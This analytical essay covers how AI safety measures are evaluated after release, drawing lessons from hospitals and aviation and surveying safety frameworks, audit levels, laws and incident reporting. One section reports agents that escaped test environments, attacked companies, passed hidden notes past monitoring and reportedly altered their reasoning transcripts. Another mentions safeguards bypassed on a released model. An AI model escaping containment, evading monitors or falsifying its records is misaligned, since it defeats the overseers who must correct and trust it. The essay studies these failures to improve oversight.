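*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) examined how well methods from hazardous industries suited hospitals. It studied clinical teams at four hospitals in England and Scotland between 2014 and 2016. Two teams were working on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots in the veins. The teams had time set aside for the project and training in methods such as listing each way a process could fail. They used these methods to look for hazards before anyone was hurt, then planned 42 risk controls.

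Two of the researchers independently placed each of the 42 controls in the NIOSH hierarchy. They agreed on 36 and settled the rest by discussion. None of the controls removed a hazard altogether, and 35 were administrative, which are supposedly weak. Six were engineering controls, including prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. One was a substitution, in which a hospital replaced its three types of device for preventing blood clots with a single standard pump.

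One explanation is that the teams were bad at designing controls. An earlier review of hospital investigations after incidents gives this some support, since it also found that 78% of controls were administrative. Liberati and colleagues take the possibility seriously but argue that the ranking itself fits clinical work poorly, for three reasons.

The first is that the hierarchy ranks a control by its type, regardless of its quality. The 35 administrative controls included measures as different as a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis in one place, more senior nursing support, twice-daily team briefings and a noticeboard for the month's best performers. Training alone can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation of an emergency, and both get the same rank.

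It also doesn't account for whether a control suits the hazard. If nurses miss sepsis because they have never learned its unusual signs, training can be a better choice than new equipment, even though it is supposedly a weak control, because it addresses the cause and the equipment might not.

Finally, the hierarchy leaves out what it takes to put a control into practice. A hospital may need support from senior managers and from doctors their colleagues respect before staff will adopt a new procedure. The same procedure could succeed on one ward and fail on another.

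Hospitals also cannot remove people from the work as easily as a factory can. THIS Institute's *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a summary of the study, adds that trying to eliminate reliance on human behaviour would introduce new risks. For example, software that always waits for a pharmacist's approval could delay an urgent drug at night.

These are good reasons to doubt the ranking, but the study did not test it. Liberati and colleagues classified the controls without measuring whether they reduced harm, so the 35 administrative controls may have been as weak as their rank in the hierarchy implies. Their evidence that such controls can work well comes from other healthcare research. The study also covered only four hospitals, all in a programme whose other two sites never got as far as developing controls.

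The other borrowed methods seem to have transferred better to medicine. The four teams found hazards with them, though the study did not compare these with what the teams would have found otherwise. Liberati and colleagues also see some use for the hierarchy as a set of prompts. They cite work by Card and colleagues, who turned its levels into questions for a structured brainstorming session and found that people thought of more controls, and more varied ones. A team using the hierarchy this way still has to find out which controls work on its own wards.

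## Company promises, outside evaluators and laws in 2025 and 2026

When researchers showed that Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases, no hospital had to stop using it. Similarly, AI developers don't have to act when a safety measure fails after release, unless they have promised to or a law requires it. Most of their promises are in their safety frameworks.

### What the frameworks promise about repeat testing

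Twelve companies have published safety frameworks to meet commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, evaluation frequency, covers how often a company will repeat its tests of what a model can do. Repeat tests matter because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable, such as connecting it to better tools, so a model that could not help with a cyberattack at launch might be able to a year later.

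For full marks, a company must schedule tests by both time and growth in the computing power used for training, and give reasons for the schedule. Only Anthropic used both. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and Microsoft promised them at least every six months.

A separate group of criteria covers whether the company checks that its safety measures still work. The company's method for noticing a failure counts for 40% of the group's score, outside review of that method for 30%, and repetition of the tests by outsiders for 30%.

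| Company | Evaluation frequency | Checking that safety measures still work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 43% |
| Naver | 90% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4% |
| G42 | 50% | 21% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 20% |
| Cohere | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Microsoft promised regular capability tests but almost nothing about checking its safety measures, while OpenAI did the reverse. Regular capability tests would not reveal the fault in the earlier self-harm example, because a crisis measure can weaken while the model's abilities stay the same.

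Even in their earliest frameworks, companies promised some tests after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that compared three of these frameworks, found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment. But these evaluations were meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, so they could have missed the same fault.

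Where the frameworks cover safety measures, they do not specify when companies must check them. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic's framework required the company to decide in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted risk, and to review the system "on a reasonable cadence". Meta wrote that observing its models in use would help it assess whether its measures were adequate. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of successful jailbreaks. Without a target, a company can find that a safeguard has worsened, do nothing, and still keep its promise.

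These scores measure promises, and a company's practice can be better or worse. OpenAI scored zero for evaluation frequency, yet it pays people to attack safeguards already in use. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety document. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also helped write G42's framework, so G42's scores deserve some caution.

### Weaker pledges in 2026

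Anthropic's 100% is out of date because it applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The new policy moved away from the pledge to pause even if competitors did not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

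Seven experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute is an advocacy organisation whose chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades therefore reflect a particular view of the risks, but anyone can check the weakened pledges against the published policies. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers re-testing a safety measure after release.

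A pledge to pause gives a bad test result a consequence, which the FAA's risk estimate for the 737 MAX lacked. However, the pledges mostly concerned developing more powerful models, and the frameworks were vaguer about withdrawing a product already in use. In the versions that SaferAI scored, OpenAI's framework did not address withdrawal, Anthropic's mentioned it as a last resort, and xAI's stated that the company "may" temporarily shut a system down.

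A reasonable argument for flexibility is that evidence about these risks is uncertain, and that a company that knows a bad result will force it to stop has a reason to interpret the result favourably. But this is at least as good an argument for having someone outside the company interpret the result.

A safety framework creates a duty, but the company writes the framework and can change it. Few frameworks address the time, money or skills needed to carry out that duty. Anthropic's 2025 policy went furthest, by assigning a named officer to oversee its implementation, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". This role resembles that of the accountable executive in aviation, although no regulator required it.

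### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation. They had also breached a second company. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests.

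The incidents show that two of the best-resourced developers relied on protections they had not shown to work. The incidents are not examples of a safety measure failing after release, because no member of the public was using these systems.

Both companies acknowledged that some of their usual protections had been off. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its models had run without the safety monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

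Turning safeguards off can be sensible when a developer wants to measure a model's full abilities. But the developer then depends on containment and monitoring, which also need testing. One easy test is to stage a harmless breach of the rules and see whether anyone gets an alert. OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the attack, so the company had time to discover that the monitoring was inadequate.

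Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing in September that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and without enough red-teaming may have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not name any. He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before release may not represent how their models are actually used. The *AI Safety Index* had recommended in July that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company, instead of afterwards.

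Investigators also had trouble establishing what had happened. Chan called the AI tools they used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. If so, a company that relies on such records needs a way to check that they are complete.

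The companies responded by stopping some of their work. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. OpenAI paused some training during the summer. In September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

Within weeks of a serious failure, both companies made time by pausing and found skilled staff by reassigning engineers. This suggests that any earlier shortage of time or staff was partly a matter of priorities, although the engineers had to leave other work. The response also does not show that the repaired measures work. OpenAI's second escape came after its first round of changes, so a company in this position would have good reason to test each repair before relying on it.

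### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Public trust in the companies' own checks was low after these incidents, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outsiders. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate it, with access similar to that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls this the field's first embedded partnership of its kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

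Evaluators embedded in a company need not finish before a launch date, as outside evaluators have had to, and could in principle read logs and update history that are not visible through an API. They could then check whether a safety measure that worked in March still works in June. Whether they do will depend on their instructions, because employee-like access is equally useful for a single assessment before release.

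Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship. An evaluator with a commercial interest in a product's success may hesitate to report that it is unsafe. The companies did not mention this potential conflict in their press releases. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the releases.

More traditional evaluators depend on developers for time to test. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It had to narrow its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10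 to 14 days' notice.

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo attributes the rush to the companies having "all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This conflict of interest is subtler than Accenture's, and the disclosure at least lets readers take it into account.

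These accounts cover tests before release, so the short deadlines do not directly explain a lack of tests afterwards. However, depending on a company's goodwill can still affect what evaluators publish about its released models.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

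The accord's promise of monitoring might help after release, but a company could keep it by collecting data that do not show whether its safety measures work. An auditor could likewise assess "safety practices" by reading policies, without testing a filter. The accord does not give evaluators time or skills, and it leaves companies to pay for them.

Even with more time and independence, evaluators would still have problems with their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluation results beyond the settings of the test. He also gave an example of a result he considers meaningful, fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of goals beyond those tasks. Evaluators can therefore answer some questions well, but a company cannot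 assume they will answer all of its questions.

### Four levels of audit

An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to inspecting its models, and readers often cannot tell which an auditor has done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At higher levels, the auditor takes fewer of the company's statements on trust, sees more, and covers the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety.

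| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
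| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Developers change their models and the software around them so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when any of them no longer applies.

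In the self-harm example, an auditor might certify that the measure catches at least 90% of risky conversations, as long as the model and the filter do not change. The update would end the certificate, even if nobody had yet noticed the fall to 80%. The company would have to retest the measure before it could claim the auditor's approval again.

Repeating a full audit after every update would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. For things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its API, they suggest automatic monitoring. A routine check would then be closer in cost to replaying saved conversations than to running a red team.

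They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they audited. They want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture may provide deep access, but the press releases would not satisfy the disclosure rule.

The levels would give evaluators a clearer method but would not increase the number of evaluators. To address this, the proposal calls for accreditation, research funding and a body to oversee the auditors. Insurers and government buyers could provide some of the incentive for audits by asking for them before they cover or buy a system. Several contributors work for evaluation organisations that would get more business if audits became common, so they are not disinterested judges of whether the benefit would justify the cost.

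### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An outside test protects users only if somebody fixes the faults it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such fixes. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

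Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented response from the developer that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the developer credited the finding for it.

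This definition is strict, so companies may have acted more often than the figure suggests. A company might repair a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or fix it in the next model without saying who had noticed it. The 86% is therefore the share of findings for which an outsider cannot confirm that the company took specific, proportionate action in response, not the share that companies ignored.

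The 25 documented responses may not all have worked either, since a company can announce a safeguard that fails, and only another test would reveal this. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, as in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works are not independent support for this idea.

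The researchers documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. If companies can usually leave findings unanswered, giving evaluators more time will produce more findings but not necessarily more fixes.

### Laws that reach released models

Kokotajlo told NPR that legal mandates for outside evaluation would change the balance of power. NPR reported that no such law existed at the time of the White House accord, though Illinois SB 315 may be an exception. The value of any audit law for released products depends on whether it requires the auditor to test safety measures or only to check that the developer followed its own policy.

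Three other laws set duties for the developers of the most capable models. This is their position as of December 2026:

| Law | Developers it covers | When it applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
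| California SB 53 (main duties) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests after release. Developers must evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks that arise from the models' use, and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release, but the Act sets no schedule for repeating tests and no maximum failure rate for safeguards.

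Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code's safety chapter also includes monitoring after release and, with some exceptions, an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. These reports could prompt companies to repeat their tests, but a model can change several times between reports. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model twice in May and June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

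The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act therefore provides some expertise as well as imposing a duty, as long as the Office can hire enough people who know how to test these systems. According to NPR, the EU recommends but does not require that companies use outside evaluators of their own choosing.

A separate part of the Act is closer to medical regulation. It will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. An amendment in 2026 delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An ordinary chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

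California's SB 53 consists mainly of documentation requirements. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The framework has to explain how the company assesses whether its safety measures are adequate and how it uses outsiders to do so, but SB 53 does not set how often those measures must be tested.

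SB 53 can still make a promise to test enforceable. If a company's framework promises to re-test a safeguard every three months, the attorney general could seek a fine when the company fails to do so. But a company that promises nothing specific has little to violate. Six of the frameworks SaferAI scored got 0% for evaluation frequency, which would leave the attorney general with no schedule to enforce. SB 53 may discourage companies from making precise promises, although a strong framework helps a company's reputation, which gives it a reason to make them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

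The fine is also small for a frontier developer. At the rate assumed earlier for red-teamers, $1 million would pay five full-time testers for about a year. A company that expected at most one fine would save little or nothing by hiring them, so the fine alone is a weak reason to do so. Bad publicity from a prosecution might matter more.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the potential for a single incident to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition could cover failures of a weapons filter, but it would not cover failures of the self-harm measure in the earlier example, even if that measure missed 200 risky conversations every week.

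New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and could eventually provide some expertise. The act had not taken effect by December 2026, so it could not yet require any company to do anything about a safeguard in use.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on who would check AI systems. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify AI systems and giving certified developers some protection against lawsuits, an incentive to pay for checks. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conflicts of interest, which might have made auditors more trustworthy. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to test safety measures after release.

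In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Access stopped for 19 days. *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) reports that no government order had previously removed a commercially available frontier model from its users. This is the strongest government action on a released model so far, but export controls were not designed for testing AI.

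Under this order, an outside finding had consequences, which most such findings do not, and CAISI's testers supplied some of the necessary expertise. The order also cut off every customer over a weakness that may have helped attackers very little. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale could help officials and companies decide which failures justify withdrawing a model and which they can repair while it stays in use.

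## Which remedies transfer between industries

Aviation and medicine have remedies for most of the obstacles AI practitioners complain about. AI companies could adopt some of them almost unchanged. Others would achieve little without conditions that the older industries can rely on, such as an aircraft that stays much the same for years.

### The case for borrowing

Regulators in aviation, medicine and financial accounting do not let companies be the only judges of their own work. Williams and Scurrell want to apply the same principle to AI through three kinds of outside evaluation. Simulated users would test released systems continuously, experts would investigate the problems the simulations found, and evaluators would monitor real use. One of their reasons is that a company's own testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not notice how a child or a confused older person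 would understand a reply.

The argument about incentives is strong, but it shows only that other industries use outside checks, not how much harm those checks prevent. Williams and Scurrell leave the comparison between internal and outside evaluation of AI to future research. They also warn that evaluators can become dependent on the companies they evaluate, and that audits can become a formality that produces documents without making anyone safer. They suggest rotating the evaluators and protecting whistleblowers, as financial auditing does.

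In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of disasters to reject the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science. They treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its staff, managers and users. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for instance, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail, but the organisation did not act on the risk. Kroll and colleagues also point out that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. If a self-harm filter flags a message and the chatbot shows a crisis number that works only in another country, a test of the filter alone would not reveal the problem.

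However, disasters are a biased sample. Many organisations have rushed staff and poor communication for years without a catastrophe, so these cases show that such conditions can contribute to an accident but not how often they do.

AI companies have taken some interest in learning from other industries. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, the company began gathering independent experts from eight fields in December 2024, including civil aviation, medical devices and pharmaceuticals. One lesson discussed in its podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, is that testing must be rigorous, standardised and interpretable to be a reliable tool of governance. Practitioners at the NIST workshops said they lacked standardisation.

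### Contested measures and deliberate attackers

Remedies from other industries may not transfer to AI because people disagree about what an AI evaluation should measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is more contested than a clinical endpoint (the outcome that a drug trial measures) or an airworthiness standard.

Medicine also has disputes over definitions. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, but the researchers could still test Epic's model because they stated their definition and applied it to every patient. A disputed definition also matters less when a company compares two versions of its own product. If one clinician considers 1,000 of a week's conversations risky and another considers 1,500 risky, they will disagree about how many the self-harm measure misses. But if neither changes their definition, they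 will probably still agree that the measure got worse after the update.

Deliberate attackers are a more serious difficulty because they look for ways around a safety measure, whereas ice on a wing does not adapt to the de-icing system. A weapons filter therefore needs a red team as well as aviation's methods. The objection is much weaker for the self-harm measure.

Some engineering ideas are useful against attackers as well. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests examining AI guardrails for common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a product has two filters, and each misses 5% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous request in 400 gets past both. If both filters use the same underlying model and miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. One dangerous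 request in 20 still gets through, and an attacker will look for those requests.

An industry can borrow remedies from another without closely resembling it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI has far more uses than a weapon, is harder to detect and develops faster. Hatz replies that it is still useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Similarly, someone who finds that an aviation remedy depends on a condition that AI lacks can try to create that condition or find a substitute.

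### Seven remedies and their conditions

The last column describes companies that train or release AI systems as a group, so some individual companies do better.

| Remedy | Obstacle it removes | Condition that makes it work | Do AI developers meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to check controls | Little reason to test once a product earns money | A regulator can inspect the checks and demand corrections | Partly. EU law covers the most capable models but sets no schedule or maximum failure rate |
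| Re-testing after each change | Old results that no longer apply | Changes are slow, and testers know about them | Partly. Developers can record every change, but product teams often cannot see them |
| Evaluator qualifications | Lack of skill | Experts agree on what an evaluator must know | Partly. They agree more about statistics than about harm |
| Protected incident reporting | Faults that people hide or overlook | People agree on what to report and can report it safely | Mostly no |
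| Reserved staff and budget | Managers who put other work first | A named executive controls the money and answers for safety | Rarely, though a large developer could do it quickly |
| Independent investigation | Companies that judge their own failures | Investigators are separate from the company and the regulator, and can obtain evidence | Mostly no. Companies hold the records |
| Power to withdraw a product | Bad results that change nothing | Someone has the authority and has decided when to use it | Partly. Many can restore an old version quickly, but few say which result would make them do so |

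Money is the easiest of these conditions to meet. A large developer could give one executive both the testing budget and responsibility for the results, as 14 CFR Part 5 requires of airlines. It could probably find the testers too, since Anthropic quickly reassigned engineers after its incidents. A five-person start-up may have nobody to spare, and a legal duty would not change that. It would need a test that takes less staff time or help from the model's developer.

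Investigation is harder to arrange. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they run, points out that aviation separates the airlines from both the regulator and the accident investigators. Without this separation, airlines tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. An AI investigator would also need the conversation logs, the exact version of the model and the filter settings, which are all held by the AI company. Requiring the company to preserve them after a serious failure would be a sensible first step, even before an investigating body exists.

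### Re-testing a product that keeps changing

Aviation organisations can re-test after a change because their systems change slowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that changes to air traffic systems often have to complete several weeks of simulation without an incident before controllers use them. An AI developer that updates its chatbot every four weeks might consider such a wait impossible.

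If every update is tested for six weeks, each one reaches users six weeks late, but the developer can still release one every four weeks because the tests can overlap. The developer has to pay for two tests at once and may have to discard a later update that builds on a failed one. It also needs a way to release urgent fixes sooner and test them fully afterwards. A frontier developer has the resources to do all of this, though it may not want to release its improvements six weeks later than its competitors.

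McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering treats the original deployment as the critical decision and gives later updates less scrutiny. AI developers would therefore have to be better at re-testing than the industries whose remedies they borrow.

A developer can at least log every change to its own chatbot automatically, though product teams that build on the same model may never see the log.

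Even a company that tests every change can miss a gradual decline. Suppose it accepts any update that lowers the catch rate of its self-harm safety measure by less than two percentage points. If each monthly update lowers the rate by one point, all twelve will pass, and the rate will fall from 95% to 83% in a year. The company should compare each version with the original version as well as with last month's.

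It also has to decide when old evidence expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors" released within four months but did not tie the four-month limit to anything measurable.

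A date is a poor way to decide when to reassess, because developers are trying to improve some of the same abilities, such as planning, which also make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the events that should trigger a reassessment, including a model update, a jump in ability, a new use and new information about threats.

### What evaluators need to know

The same review shows how much time and experience skilled evaluation takes. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months, to complete one round of comments on a published document. Between them they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, but some had never worked on a safety case before. The more experienced members found it easier to spot problems on the first reading.

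That observation supports requiring qualifications for evaluators, although it rests on the team's own judgement of six people. It also suggests that a single licence would be hard to design. A safety engineer may recognise a gap in an argument but know little about how a language model behaves, and neither kind of expertise helps anyone recognise a veiled sign of suicide risk. Williams and Scurrell would include clinical and developmental expertise in any accreditation standard. But even psychiatrists have struggled to agree on which chatbot replies are harmful, so it is unclear which answers examiners would mark as correct.

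An accrediting body could begin with the practices that experts already agree on, such as how to draw a sample, grade replies without knowing which version produced them, and disclose financial ties. It could test other skills by performance, for example by planting ten faults in a chatbot and counting how many a candidate finds. Examiners would have to agree that the ten faults are faults, but they wouldn't need an agreed syllabus. However, the test would only measure skill at finding the kinds of fault that the examiners had thought of.

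A review that takes four person-months is far too slow to repeat after every monthly update. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible. To speed it up, senior evaluators could design the test and approve its thresholds once a year, and less experienced staff could run it after each change.

### What counts as an incident

Airlines and pilots can learn from each other's reports because they largely agree on what to report. The AI industry has no such agreement, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate.

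The main public databases already differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system was allegedly involved in harm or near harm. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also includes hazards, and AIAAIC includes controversies.

Incident counts are also unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows. Articles about one incident often appear over months, so the monitor may record it as several entries.

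The update made the self-harm measure miss 200 risky conversations a week instead of 50. How many incidents the company has to report depends on what counts as an incident. If every miss counts, it has 200 to report each week. If only actual harm counts, it may have none, because it seldom learns what happened to the users. If the weakening of the measure counts as the incident, it has one. A regulator reading the reports might therefore see a crisis, a safe product or a single technical fault.

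People agree much more about how to classify incidents once a database has recorded them. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), two coders labelled each of 1,901 incidents. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to analyse reports, but they don't cover events that no database contains. The weaker agreement on deployers is a practical problem, because a report is of little use if nobody knows who should fix the fault.

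Even a good report on one product may not apply to another. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool that matches past incidents to new products, treats whether a report applies as a judgement about context. Two airlines that fly the same aircraft can be fairly sure that a fault in one fleet matters to the other. The closest equivalent in AI is two products built on the same version of a model, but their filters and users may be quite different.

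Companies could avoid much of the dispute by starting with a narrow definition of an incident, such as any case in which a safety measure falls below a threshold that the company set in advance. Nobody would have to prove harm, and the update above would produce one report. Because a company could set a very low threshold, the report would have to state it.

People who report failures also need protection. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping reports separate from legal liability, as aviation does. This is a particular concern for AI companies because an internal record of conversations that a safety measure missed could become evidence in a lawsuit by a user's family. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot learn from reports that stay private. A possible compromise is to give full reports to investigators and publish summaries. The legal protection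 should not cover a company that knew about a fault and left it in place.

### A simulation of the evaluation market

It is hard to run an experiment on a whole industry, so Dave and colleagues simulated one. The simulation contains six AI companies, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month. In one version, language models make strategic decisions, such as how much to spend on safety, for the companies, the regulator and the funders. In another, simple rules determine these decisions.

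Every company's AI has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark rewards a different mix of them. Customers need a somewhat different mix from the one benchmarks reward overall, so a company can raise its scores more than it raises customer satisfaction. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best.

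The main intervention was to keep the test questions secret. Companies cannot train on questions they have not seen, so private tests should produce more accurate scores. In ten runs with language models for each arrangement, moving from fully public to fully private tests shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks. In every run, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With simple rules instead of language models, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

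The reason is that the simulated private questions rewarded a slightly different mixture of abilities. If **c** is the list of an AI's abilities and **w** the weight that a test gives to each, the change in the gap is:

$$\Delta g = \mathbf{c} \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{\text{private}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{public}})$$

Suppose an AI has an ability of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. If the private version of a clinical test moves 0.1 of its weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises by 0.03, although the AI is no better at medicine. When the researchers kept the tests private but left the weights unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared. A developer that keeps its self-harm test secret could also mistake a change in the test for a change in its AI if the secret conversations are easier than the ones it used before, or of a different kind.

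In a smaller trial, the evaluator sold companies extra attempts at a test and early access to new ones. Companies could submit several versions and publish the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction grew by about 0.01 on average. The effect on market concentration went in opposite directions in the two versions of the simulation. Two runs are very weak evidence, but the wider gap fits the common concern about evaluators who depend on the companies they test.

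Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. They chose the benchmark weights themselves. The gap for clinical and legal reasoning stopped widening in the rule-based runs when they changed which benchmarks existed at the start. They also left out companies' internal evaluations.

The simulation also cannot represent a safety measure that weakens after an update, because a published score in it can only rise or stay the same. Its regulator can order audits, but the researchers did not compare runs with and without that power. They describe a study of whether audits make companies keep voluntary safety commitments, but have not run it.

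### What AI services could offer other industries

AI developers have some advantages that airlines and drug companies lack. A developer can replay saved conversations through a new version, give an update to a few users first and restore the old version within hours.

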